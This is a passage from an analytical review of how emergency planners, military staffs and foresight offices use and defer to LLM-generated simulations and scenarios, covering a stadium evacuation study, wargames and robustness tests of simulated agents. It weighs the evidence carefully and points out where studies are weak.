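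| June 2025 | About 13,000 | The whole crowd, now with families | It matched an ordinary exit |
| Summer 2025 | About 13,000 | Severe weather and bomb threats, with different procedures | It was a basis for decisions |

The 2024 version dealt with one of the planners' main worries, that students would misread an announcement or spread rumours about it. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the simulated students' posts. One anxious student treated a restriction on leaving the dormitory as a violation of rights and shared an outraged message. Changing the wording of the announcement changed which students followed it.

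The planners rejected this version even though they cared about the subject. The director for social media doubted that the messages in capital letters were realistic, because people have learned to associate capitals with spam. The director also pointed out that important conversations may happen in private chat channels the university can't see. The senior director for disaster recovery warned that acting on such a result could be dangerous, and suggested starting with something less risky. The planners questioned what the system produced even though it was impressive, and like the students who questioned the partly informed Alex, they were wary of information that nobody could check.

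Graduation was a better subject because it happens every year and the researchers could record it. The version with 500 people was crude, but its faults were useful. One specialist asked whether the model could handle a crowd of about 10,000. The other noticed that everyone moved at the same speed, and asked about people with disabilities who might need an exit with a ramp. Li and colleagues found that the planners often didn't know which details mattered until a simulation got them wrong. The biased sampling model suggests that a shared output could keep people from discussing what they know individually, but obvious mistakes in the output may prompt them to bring it up.

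However, people mostly correct what looks wrong on the screen. When the planners listed the missing features in April 2025, they did not include the families. Most of the people were missing from the simulation, but this was hard to notice because the stadium still looked full of moving dots.

The version with 3,000 people changed the planners' attitude. The senior director for disaster recovery asked to see the evacuation through to the end, then argued that volunteers should stand near the seats, where people choose an exit, because people were already colliding by the time they reached volunteers further down. The argument was sensible, but when the researchers later tested different positions with the full crowd, moving the volunteers saved almost no time. Either the earlier replay had suggested a convincing but wrong idea, or the later simulation was wrong about volunteers. The team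 had no outside evidence to determine which.

### What a calm day can confirm

In June 2025, the senior director for disaster recovery and both specialists compared the full-sized simulation with recordings and their own memories of the May ceremony. Congestion formed near the running track and people gathered around the family seats in both the simulation and the ceremony. The director said the simulation matched the 20 minutes of the ordinary exit, which gave the team "some baseline trust". The planners then began to explore emergencies. Li and colleagues call this a "trust bootstrap", in which a team checks a simulation on a routine event and then extends its trust to events that are hard or impossible to check.

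This is a reasonable response, because planners need simulations most for events they can't observe. But the match was weaker evidence than it seemed. The researchers had added families to the simulation because of what they saw at the ceremony, then compared it with recordings of the same ceremony, so the match showed that they could reproduce an exit they had already watched. Predicting the next year's exit would have been a harder test.

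Suppose the planners think the simulation is equally likely to be a good or a bad guide to a bomb threat, and that a good guide would match a calm exit 95% of the time. If a bad guide would match it only 20% of the time, a match raises the chance that the simulation is a good guide from 50% to 83% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20)). But after several rounds of correction, even a bad guide might match a calm exit 80% of the time, and a match would then raise the chance only to 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)).

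The simulation's physical layout should carry over to emergencies better than its predictions of where people go. Aisles stay the same width in a bomb threat, but people may choose their destinations differently, and the language model generated those choices. Simulated relatives and friends exchanged messages and decided together where to go next. One specialist thought the calm exit looked realistic "because they're talking to each other". Having people talk first could make the simulation wrong about an attack, when they may run before they have agreed on anything.

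Watching a replay also doesn't reveal some of the assumptions behind it or their effects. The program randomly assigned 2,000 of 2,928 students to attend with between one and eight relatives or friends, 800 to come in groups of students, and 128 to come alone. These numbers affect how many people look for each other, which could matter more or less in an emergency than in a calm exit. Researchers can, however, audit a simulation by changing such assumptions and checking whether the result still holds.

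Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed people under an active threat. They also warn that as trust in a simulation grows, people may overlook its errors and biases.

### Which proposals survived

The planners sent the northwest exit to a feasibility review and adopted two proposed changes to their procedures. One of the specialists then suggested another exit, behind the stage, where stairs lead up to university buildings and a temporary gate could replace part of the fence. The researchers simulated it and found it less efficient than the northwest exit, so the team dropped it.

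Li and colleagues present this as an example of planners critically assessing an option. It is also the clearest case in the study of a team deferring to the simulation. Someone who knew the site had proposed the exit, and the simulated result is the only reason the researchers give for why the planners rejected it.

The planners are also less likely to discover a mistake about the exit behind the stage than one about the northwest exit. If the simulation overrated the northwest exit, the reviewers may notice before it opens, although a feasibility review won't necessarily test the simulated saving of 23%. Probably nobody will find out if the simulation underrated the exit behind the stage, because nobody will review or build it. A team that uses a simulation to narrow its options therefore needs to check some of the options it rejects.

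In the planners' defence, no team can investigate every possible exit, and they can always return to this one. They also set aside some ideas that had done well in the simulations, for institutional reasons such as law enforcement's authority during a bomb threat.

Li and colleagues observe that the planners focused less on whether the simulation predicted people's exact movements than on whether it could justify a concrete change in training, staffing, announcements or infrastructure. This is normal, since planners in any institution often have to persuade someone else to pay for a change. But a precise figure can serve as a justification even if no one has tested its accuracy.

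### A simulation that planners could steer

In the 2025 study, the researchers ran the simulations and brought the results to the planners. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that let planners run simulations themselves. The system simulated 12,278 people, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fast model, to generate their decisions. Planners could move exits, police and volunteers, rewrite announcements, or return to an earlier moment and try something else. They could also click on a simulated person to ask questions or read the reason given for the person's latest decision.

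Five emergency planners with 3 to 18 years of experience took part. Each followed a guided tornado evacuation and then spent 45 minutes alone planning for an active shooter. Three of them later met for 40 minutes and spent the first ten comparing their individual results. Other researchers have proposed that people make their own judgements before group work to protect against deference, but this study had no comparison group that skipped that step, so it can't show whether it helped.

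The most useful discovery was that people with accessibility needs had to cross the entire stadium during the simulated shooting because only one accessible exit was available. One planner noticed this problem, which the team had not raised in its earlier tabletop exercises, where people talk through an imagined emergency. The team can act on the discovery with little trust in the language model, because anyone can go to the stadium and look for ramps. The planners would need to check the stadium anyway because, as they noted, the simulated venue lacked underground tunnels and some entrances that could serve as exits.

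The simulation probably didn't tell the stadium planners anything entirely new. One of them had asked about disabled people and ramps in April 2025, and the researchers then restricted wheelchair users in the simulation to certain exits, as the real ceremony does. Combining that restriction with a shooter and a map made its consequence easy to see. This is similar to solving a hidden-profile task.

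The planners also found faults. During the simulated attack, people gathered in orderly formations instead of scattering. One planner thought this was unrealistic and interviewed some of the simulated people, who said they were trying to agree with their groups before moving. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't always reliable, but this one fits how the researchers built the simulation. The same habit of seeking agreement had helped make the calm exit look realistic.

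The planner could have been wrong about how people would behave. In many disasters, people look for relatives and help strangers, and panic is less common than films suggest. The researchers had no recording of a real attack at the stadium to check her view against. Still, she identified a specific assumption and explained why she doubted it, which is what careful scrutiny of a scenario should involve.

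Another planner noticed that the simulated people gave very similar answers in interviews and questioned whether 12,000 of them represented much real variety. If one model generates similar choices for everybody, simulating more people adds little information about how people differ.

It was harder to know how to respond when the simulation contradicted a planner's expectations. One planner watched simulated people ignore his announcement and continue towards an exit near a fire. He was frustrated at first, but then decided that his expectations were biased and that the simulation had shown him something he hadn't considered. Li and colleagues interpret this as the simulation revealing a hidden assumption. He may have been right, because real people do ignore announcements. But the small language model may have handled the fire badly, and he had no evidence about real crowds that favoured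 the model over his own experience. An observer could not have told whether he had learned something about real crowds or accepted a mistake by the model.

The planners changed the simulation much more often than they inspected it. In the individual shooter sessions, they made 259 changes to exits, police, announcements and other features, but inspected simulated people only 32 times and interviewed them three times. These counts understate how much they checked, because they could also learn from the replays and summary reports. But one planner said the system had so many features that it was easy to forget the inspection tools.

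In the group session, one planner operated the system while the other two made suggestions and discussed what they saw. The three had debated accessibility, exits, police positions and announcements before using it, so they had several ideas of their own to test, unlike a team that starts its meeting with a finished scenario. But with a single operator, the group sees results only for the ideas that person tries. If the operator is also the most senior person in the room, the group may never test a junior colleague's doubts.

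The group's simulation was the longest in the study, at 185 rounds, and had the fewest deaths and the most efficient evacuation. These results may not show that discussing a shared simulation leads to better plans, because they were measured within the simulation itself. The number of deaths depended partly on values that the researchers describe as assumptions, including how fast police officers move, how long the shooter takes to reload and how likely a stampede is. It also depended on how the simulated crowd behaved in an attack, which one of the three planners had judged unrealistic. All three had practised the same scenario alone, so they may have become better at getting good results from this simulation without having a better plan for a real shooting.

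### Careful scrutiny or growing deference?

The planners seem to have scrutinised some parts of the simulations and deferred to others. They corrected the layout, the size of the crowd and the speed at which people moved, all of which they could compare with a stadium they knew. They had much less basis for judging how people would choose an exit during a bomb threat, yet they trusted the simulations on that too. Each correction made the simulation represent the ceremony more accurately, but it also gave the planners another reason to trust results that the correction had not tested. Similarly, sources that seemed supportive made Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists more willing to accept a wrong answer.

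Helping to build the simulation may have affected the planners too. They had spent months improving it and could see their own suggestions in the replays. This would make them better informed than someone who receives a finished scenario, but perhaps also more reluctant to give it up. If they reacted like Minson and Mueller's overconfident pairs, they would trust the simulation partly because it was their own work, and an outside expert who criticised it might struggle to persuade them.

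Neither study measured deference or had a control group. The planners might have chosen the northwest exit in a meeting with a map and no simulation. A simpler simulation with fixed rules for movement might also have favoured it, but Li and colleagues did not compare theirs with one. They say in *WhatIf* that they can't separate the benefits of their system from those of interactive simulation in general.

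The people who built the systems also evaluated them, mainly by interpreting transcripts of their own meetings with the planners. After more than a year of cooperation, the planners may have been reluctant to disappoint the researchers. The researchers reported many faults, which makes their account more credible, but the planners' praise is still weak evidence that the simulations were accurate. The three planners in the group session gave an average of 5.7 out of 7 when asked whether *WhatIf* was valuable for their preparations and whether they would use it in future. They could have scored it highly because they knew its faults and expected to work around them, or because finding some faults made them feel they had checked it thoroughly.

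A simple experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask each planner to rank the possible exits privately and give reasons, then show teams versions of the simulation that favoured different exits because of a planted error in how the simulated people behave. If most teams backed whichever exit their version favoured, they would be deferring to it. If they questioned the behaviour that produced the ranking, as the planner in *WhatIf* questioned the orderly crowd, their scrutiny would be protecting them from the error. The researchers would have to run this as an exercise and reveal the error before anyone changed a real evacuation plan.

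### When a provisional result enters the official record

A simulation can also influence people who were not in the room. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that a result can gain authority once it enters an official record, even if everyone first regarded it as provisional. Later decision-makers refer to it, and researchers may eventually use it as a baseline for calibrating new models. They are mainly concerned with simulations of marginalised groups, where they fear that inequality will be recorded as a technical finding, but a simulated evacuation time could gain authority in the same way.

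After each major event, the stadium planners write an after-action report on what they did and what they should improve, which would be a natural place to do this. They consult past reports when preparing for later events. In their reporting on the 2025 ceremony, they described the simulation work as "an important resource in understanding crowd dynamics". In August 2025, they recorded the decisions that followed from the simulations and committed to keep using them for planning and training.

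The first step that Luo and colleagues describe therefore took only a few months. Nobody has yet shown the later steps, in which people who read the report rely on its conclusions without examining them, but they are plausible. For example, a planner who joins the team in 2028 will not have seen the simulated students walking through an empty rectangle or heard her colleagues ask about ramps. She may know only that the university has used the simulation for three years and that it favoured the northwest exit.

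Luo and colleagues also distinguish between people who can question a model's assumptions and people who lack the knowledge to question them and have to defer. The five planners had more than a year to ask questions. The officials who decide whether to pay for a new exit may receive only a summary and an assurance that experienced planners trust the simulation. The planners extended their trust in it from a calm day to an emergency, and the officials could extend that trust further without having seen either comparison.

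To reduce such risks, Luo and colleagues want independent validation, so that whoever commissions a simulation does not control how it is tested. In the stadium study, the simulation's builders and prospective users judged together whether it matched the ceremony. Luo and colleagues also want the people being simulated to help choose the scenarios and judge the results, because they may notice errors that technical reviewers miss. A graduate who uses a wheelchair could perhaps have told the planners about the accessible exit before they ran the 12,278-person simulation.

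Luo and colleagues describe what could go wrong, but they do not document a case in which an LLM simulation gained unwarranted authority in this way. They cite the stadium study as an example of how simulations could help. Leaving simulations out of official records would also make decisions harder to challenge, because later readers wouldn't know what had influenced those decisions. Luo and colleagues instead propose reports that explain who built a simulation, how they validated it, who should interpret it and how people have used it. For the stadium, such a report could state that volunteers had trained with a version that contained no families, that nobody had compared the simulation with a real emergency, and that the team had dropped the exit behind the stage after a simulated comparison. A future planner would then know that the exit might be worth reconsidering.

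## Reports from wargames, staff exercises and foresight offices

Researchers watched the stadium planners for more than a year, but most evidence about AI in military staffs and foresight offices comes from surveys and from accounts by people who ran or joined the exercises. These settings are closer to real policy work than any laboratory, but few of the accounts compare similar teams with and without AI. Many of the writers also want to persuade their institutions to use AI more, or more cautiously.

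### Two exercises at the Army War College

On 18 July 2025, officers on a US Army War College course played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of earlier experience. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) explain in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that, during a week-long game that May, staff had found that Donovan guessed at figures such as movement times instead of calculating them.

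As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, which the players did not notice until thirty minutes into the game. One of them still answered, "The machine said it was okay."

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the plan anchored the team's thinking, and that automation bias delayed necessary changes and nearly lost the team the game. The remark sounds like the strong form of automation bias, because the players had already noticed the flaw. But it was a single remark by one player, who may have been explaining why the team had first accepted the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf don't say how long the delay lasted or how a team without Donovan fared, and officers planning without AI also overlook shortages. Playing the game probably helped expose the mistake, because players who run short of something find out quickly, a warning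 that a team only discussing a scenario doesn't get.

The other exercise, on 1 July, involved Army strategists in their basic course, who had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they clearly hadn't just adopted it. But the students' proposals left out Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have addressed, and Donovan's output didn't mention it either.

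The July 18 team followed a bad plan, while Taiwan was missing from both the strategists' discussion and Donovan's output. The strategists argued about how hard to hit back because they disliked what Donovan had proposed, but nothing prompted them to discuss Taiwan. An observer who measured only how far they agreed with Donovan would have judged them independent and missed the omission.

Donovan probably didn't cause this omission. The facilitator said student proposals had been neglecting Taiwan since it dropped out of the news, which suggests these students would have missed it anyway.

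Wilcox and Metcalf go much further, arguing that generative AI is inherently incapable of "abductive" reasoning, by which they mean drawing inferences about unprecedented problems, and that no amount of prompting will change this. Their observations don't establish this. Conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan is hardly unprecedented, and GPT-4o's training text must have included a great deal about it. Neither the exercise scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so Donovan may have used only the material it was given. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report that anyone asked Donovan what the students had overlooked, which would have been an easy check. They do describe the evidence from both exercises as "anecdotal and experiential".

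### Exercises that favour AI

A later exercise at another Army school went much better. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes a wargame on 12 November 2025 in which two groups of 16 officers tested plans they had developed over three days. An AI agent adjudicated their moves using the exercise scenario, military doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities. The groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working without AI completed one or two.

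On the sixth turn, the agent pointed out a critical fuel shortage at a staging base, which the supply officers had not noticed. Here the AI corrected an omission instead of sharing it, possibly because the shortage followed from consumption figures it was already tracking, whereas nothing in the strategists' material pointed to Taiwan. If that is right, a model will be better at finding what a team's own information implies than at showing that the information is too narrow, but two anecdotes are not enough to establish this.

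The officers also overruled the agent. They made enemy missiles deadlier when it underestimated them, and used the tables to correct optimistic estimates of losses. This is good evidence that they didn't accept everything, but an account by participants can include only the errors that participants caught. They checked each result in a huddle of 60 to 90 seconds. The agent's reports were usually 800 to 1,200 words long, which would take most people three to five minutes to read. Turns lasted 15 to 25 minutes, so the officers had time to read the reports before the huddle, but they can't have discussed many of the claims during it.

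The November officers had made their own plans before the AI judged them, while the War College team asked the AI for a plan at the start. This fits the theory that an early output anchors a group. However, the November officers also had two hours of training that covered overriding the AI, and better reference material to check it against. Either could explain why they did better.

Instructors and students at the college wrote the account, and they want AI to become the default in its planning exercises. Some of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They say the AI-assisted groups identified 40% more risks and possible developments, but not how many mattered. They also suggest that hundreds of simulated repetitions within each turn made nine turns equivalent to 900. Those repetitions all relied on the same agent and tables, so any error in the agent or tables would have affected all of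 them.

The US Air Force has produced the strongest figures in favour of AI planning. In September 2025, it gave the same battle-management problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, to AI tools and to American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made without it. The tools took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people.

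The comparison favoured the machine in several ways, as the colonel in charge told reporters for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material, and the company behind the best tool had reworked all of it into a form its software could use. The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for human performance in general. The figures therefore don't establish that officers should usually defer to the tool rather than overrule it on instinct.

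Weather is another reason for caution. In the previous experiment in the series, an AI produced a plan in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person, but some plans had subtle faults. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, one fault was proposing infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. The September experiment didn't fully simulate weather, and staff added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield, so the tools may have had fewer chances to repeat that kind of mistake.

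Software can generate solutions faster than staff can examine them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, with accuracy on a par with people's. Staff would have to let the software rank the solutions or look only at the first few.

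One lieutenant told Henley that she was sceptical at first, but came to trust the AI more when she saw that some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Building on an imperfect draft is sensible if she can tell which 20% is wrong. The published results compare human plans with machine plans, so they can't show whether she could. Even Scale AI, which sells Donovan and wants armed forces to use AI more widely, describes experiments in AI wargaming as fragmented and says they have produced too little comparative evidence.

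### What foresight practitioners say

In mid-2025, the World Economic Forum and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed civilian foresight offices, questioning 167 experts from 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work. According to the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), 69% of these users analysed trends with it, 63% developed scenarios and 60% scanned for emerging issues.

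The surveyed experts most often named saving time as a benefit of AI (39%), well ahead of new ideas (12%) and better quality or broader scope (7%). The most common complaint, at 30%, was that outputs were unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Others complained that they couldn't see the reasoning behind an output, or that models relied too heavily on Western and English-language sources. Like Wilcox and Metcalf, some experts thought that AI draws too much on existing knowledge to anticipate unlikely disruptions, but a survey can't test whether they were right.

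Foresight experts may defer to AI even though many of them distrust it. Someone who distrusts AI in general can still accept a particular scenario because it reads well and time is short. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment suggested that people are poor judges of their own deference, and an expert can't report an omission she never noticed.

The survey's findings on benefits are similarly hard to interpret. Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. Experience may have taught the users what it was good for, or people who found it useless may have stopped using it. In the private sector, 93% of respondents said they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector, but nobody tested those skills. In the aircraft-identification experiment, people who knew a little about AI were the most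 prone to automation bias.

Only 27% of users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for this work. One of the survey's recommendations is to check results by using different AI tools in parallel, which will help only if the tools make different mistakes. The two most popular tools were Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models at the time.

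### Scenarios in minutes

The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) gave an early example of saving time with AI in December 2023. Two of its staff each had to prepare for a strategy meeting, one about communications and the other about a research programme with a partner facing political change. Developing scenarios properly would have taken weeks of research and workshops, but they had only minutes. *Instant Scenarios* sets out the seven prompts they used instead.

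The staff first described their organisation, the other players and outside factors such as elections, then asked the AI for the organisation's main objectives and for changes that could disrupt them. The AI combined these into four contrasting stories with catchy names, wrote two strategic questions for each, and summarised everything in a table of opportunities and threats. The staff planned to use the results in briefing notes, presentations and posters.

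They called the method "fast-food foresight", recommended it only to experienced futurists, and advised them to check for bias and disclose that an AI had written the text. They considered the scenarios good enough for informal discussion among critical colleagues but not for official publication.

Their main reassurance, that "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you," is less convincing, because their prompts asked it to choose the objectives, imagine the disruptions and decide which questions the organisation should be asking. They gave it feedback at each step and could add ideas, but colleagues who receive the briefing note see only the finished table. If the table omits a threat, the questions below it will probably leave it out too, and the meeting may use those questions as its agenda.

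The staff did not report how any of the meetings went, and they asked readers who tried the method to send in their results. *Instant Scenarios* is therefore evidence that officials were preparing meetings this way, but it does not show how the method affected their decisions.

### Who owns a scenario that an AI wrote?

Foresight practitioners want people to feel that scenarios belong to them, because managers seldom act on a report somebody else wrote. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tested whether an AI could help create this sense of ownership. They ran a one-day workshop on the future of recycling for ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Sweden.

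Two groups of managers each chose how seven trends would develop, including how complex products would become, what energy would cost and who would manage waste. While the managers listened to a presentation, a facilitator entered their choices into ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which wrote a scenario for each group. The groups then discussed what the scenarios would mean for their company, and their notes became the basis for a strategy and a roadmap.

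Six managers answered a survey in the following weeks. When asked whether creating a scenario had made them feel ownership of it, five gave 4 out of 5 and one gave 3. They also agreed that ChatGPT had added value, with an average score of 4.3. The manager who gave 3 for ownership remembered "almost nothing" about the scenarios but still gave ChatGPT a 4.

The ratings suggest that people can feel they own a text after choosing its elements, even if they wrote none of it. But there was no workshop without AI for comparison, and the survey asked people whether they agreed that creating the scenario had given them a feeling of ownership. In the startup experiment, which had a comparison group, people who used a chatbot felt less ownership of their lists than people who worked alone.

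Persson and colleagues also wanted to know whether managers would favour the scenario they had helped to create. Three of the six thought theirs captured the future best, and the researchers took this as a sign that creating a scenario doesn't bias people towards it. However, there were four scenarios to choose from, because the researchers had prepared two in advance, so only about a quarter of the managers would have chosen their own if they had no preference for it. Half did, although with six answers the difference could easily be due to chance.

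The ratings matter less than a difference between two of the scenarios. One group chose a future in which producers and private companies manage most waste, and ChatGPT wrote that this led to "a lack of coordination and efficiency". A scenario that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT made the same assumption, but in it private companies saw waste as a critical resource and made products easier to recycle. The other trends differed between the two scenarios, which may have affected their tone, but neither gave any evidence for what private management would do.

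After reading the gloomier version, the group agreed that their company needed to show more leadership in its networks. That may be good advice, but ChatGPT had supplied the poor coordination that made leadership seem necessary. The managers had chosen only who would manage the waste. People who feel they own a scenario may not realise which parts of it came from the model. The managers did question some of what they read, as when ChatGPT treated a trend as good news and some of them thought it was bad. But people notice a story that clashes with their opinion much more easily than one that supports it, and managers of a public company may have been disinclined to dispute that private management would go badly.

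### Could generated crises make escalation seem normal?

One argument in research on nuclear strategy is that AI-generated crisis scenarios could make a real crisis more dangerous. According to this argument, models often write stories that end in extreme escalation, and planners who read many of them start to regard such endings as normal and build them into their plans. In a real crisis, an AI system then presents an ambiguous move, such as a military exercise, as probable preparation for an attack. One side raises its alert level as a precaution, the other side's system treats this as a sign of hostility, and each country ends up reacting to the other's precautions.

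Some direct evidence supports the first step. Language models playing countries in simulated conflicts have repeatedly escalated them, and Donovan's first recommendation on 1 July was more aggressive than the policy the students chose. Researchers have also run the same wargame with 214 experts and with language models, which is a better test of whether models are unusually aggressive. A common explanation, plausible but unproven, is that models learn mostly from crises that turned into wars, because people write more about those than about crises that faded away.

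The evidence that such stories would come to seem normal is indirect. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters rated a breakdown in superpower relations as more likely when the question included a cause for it, but they each read one short description, not dozens of scenarios over several years. Repetition could instead make planners more careful to avoid the endings they keep reading about. The strategists on 1 July saw an aggressive proposal and chose restraint. Military planners imagined nuclear wars in detail long before language models existed, so the question is what a much larger supply would add.

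Scenarios have influenced plans. The Swedish managers' discussion of their scenarios contributed to a roadmap, and the stadium planners recorded decisions that followed from their simulation. Neither case involved an adversary, and there is no public evidence that a generated escalation scenario has changed a country's military posture.

It is uncertain whether leaders would accept an AI's interpretation of an ambiguous move. Radiologists and physicians have followed wrong outputs when better evidence was available, and leaders in a crisis would have less time and less evidence to check an output against. But in a 2024 crisis game about Taiwan, players slowed down to examine the reasoning behind an AI's recommendations. Delay can also be dangerous, but the argument predicts that leaders would rush to act.

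The last step, in which two countries' systems drive each other towards war, is conjecture and has been illustrated only with invented crises. Even without AI, countries have often mistaken each other's precautions for threats, but nobody has shown that generated scenarios make such mistakes more likely.

The argument is itself a detailed scenario, and its chain of reasonable steps may make it seem more likely than it is. But even a small chance of nuclear war would be far too high, so a defence ministry that found the argument convincing would have good reason to test its earlier steps in ordinary wargames before treating the final step as likely.

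## How closely simulated outcomes match human behaviour

Deferring to a simulation does harm only when the simulation is wrong and the team doesn't notice. Suppose a simulation is wrong on 30% of the questions a team asks, and the team catches a third of those errors. The team would then act on a wrong result 20% of the time. If the simulation were wrong on only 5% of questions and the team still caught a third of the errors, it would act on a wrong result about 3% of the time, and making the team more suspicious might do more harm than good.

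Researchers can measure how often simulations are wrong by comparing simulated people with real people in the same situation. Where that is impossible, as with an attack on a stadium, they can check whether a simulation gives the same answer when they rerun it or change a detail that shouldn't matter. A team has little reason to trust a result that fails either check, but a result that passes both can still be wrong.

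### Expert teams and simulated teams

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 experts with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds. Working in 48 teams, the experts advised the American president in a fictional crisis between a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first chose a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. After the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, they chose again. They had 21 possible actions over the two moves, none clearly the best.

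Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 2023 and 2024 played the same game separately. In each simulated game, one model received descriptions of six players, wrote their discussion and stated what the team would do. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

| | Expert teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen about as often as by experts (of 21) | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
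| Chance of aggressive action in the second move after aggressive action in the first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| The same chance after de-escalatory action in the first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The top row probably overstates the agreement. It counts an action as a match whenever the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with only 48 human teams they could easily have missed real differences. It also weights all actions equally, so a model could score well by matching the experts on sanctions and intelligence-gathering while differing on whether to open fire.

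GPT-3.5 has the highest score but doesn't seem to be the best substitute for experts. The president's instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. Adding these instructions to the prompt made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they chose some of the options for holding fire less often.

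The models were more aggressive than the human experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. After the misfire, all three were more likely to increase defence production. A team told only that models tend to escalate would not know which of these results to correct, or by how much.

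The models chose more aggressive actions when they wrote out a simulated discussion than when they stated the team's decision directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but GPT-4o tended to exceed it. Longer discussions also moved all three models further from the number of actions that human teams typically chose. The researchers settled on about 1,050 words of discussion per move after seeing these results, so the models might match experts less well in a new game.

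The simulated discussions were poor imitations of human ones. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when prompted to disagree, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". The simulated crowd in *WhatIf* was similarly agreeable, gathering in orderly groups during a shooting. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to what the teams did. A ministry could therefore have changed a foreign leader's description to make them more hawkish, seen the same outcome in a crisis, and wrongly concluded that the leader's character didn't matter.

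Later models probably write more convincing discussions, as Lamparth and colleagues expected, but their decisions are not necessarily closer to those of experts. GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions than the older GPT-3.5 did. Even a perfect match would show only that a model can reproduce how experts play a wargame, and those experts might act differently in a real crisis.

### When a change of wording changes the outcome

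More recent models can also be very sensitive to how a researcher describes the simulated people. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each version of the game 30 times.

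Each player's prompt included a persona, a short description of the character the model should play. The persona instructed the model to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns it could exploit and adjust its strategy. Some prompts gave the persona as two sentences of prose and others as four bullet points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet points than with the prose. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was about 1 point.

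Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, followed this up with a fuller analysis. For GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98.2% with prose to 23.0% with bullet points, now a difference of 75.2 points. They also tried a persona in table form, different descriptions of the same game, and different ways of laying out the history of earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation that each kind of change produced, in percentage points:

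| Model | Format of the persona | Description of the game | Layout of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

(DeepSeek's 7.7 is the largest gap between any two of the three persona formats, while the earlier figure of 1 point compares only prose with bullet points. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.)

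The two personas differed slightly in content. The prose version mentions at the end that the player should stay competitive, while the list makes staying "strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, which could encourage defection. The program also counted an unreadable answer as a defection after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would appear less cooperative. Neither explanation would reassure a policy team, because most people who write prompts would treat the two versions as interchangeable and have no reason to try both.

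Testing simulated people one at a time may not reveal how strongly a persona's format affects their behaviour. Changing the persona from prose to bullet points shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against simple programs with fixed strategies, and by about three times as much when two copies of it played each other. A likely reason is that one player's defection provokes the other's, so a small initial difference grows. Interaction also increased the effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it in DeepSeek-V3.2.

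In another test, 100 simulated people posted and replied to each other on a social network. When GPT-5.2's personas were changed from bullet points to prose, the simulated people took the same kind of action 99.7% of the time, but they chose the same person to reply to or repost only 55.1% of the time. The groups that formed were also less divided by opinion. Similarly, people in a simulated evacuation might walk sensibly towards an exit in both versions, so that both replays looked realistic, but which exit they chose could depend on the prompt's formatting.

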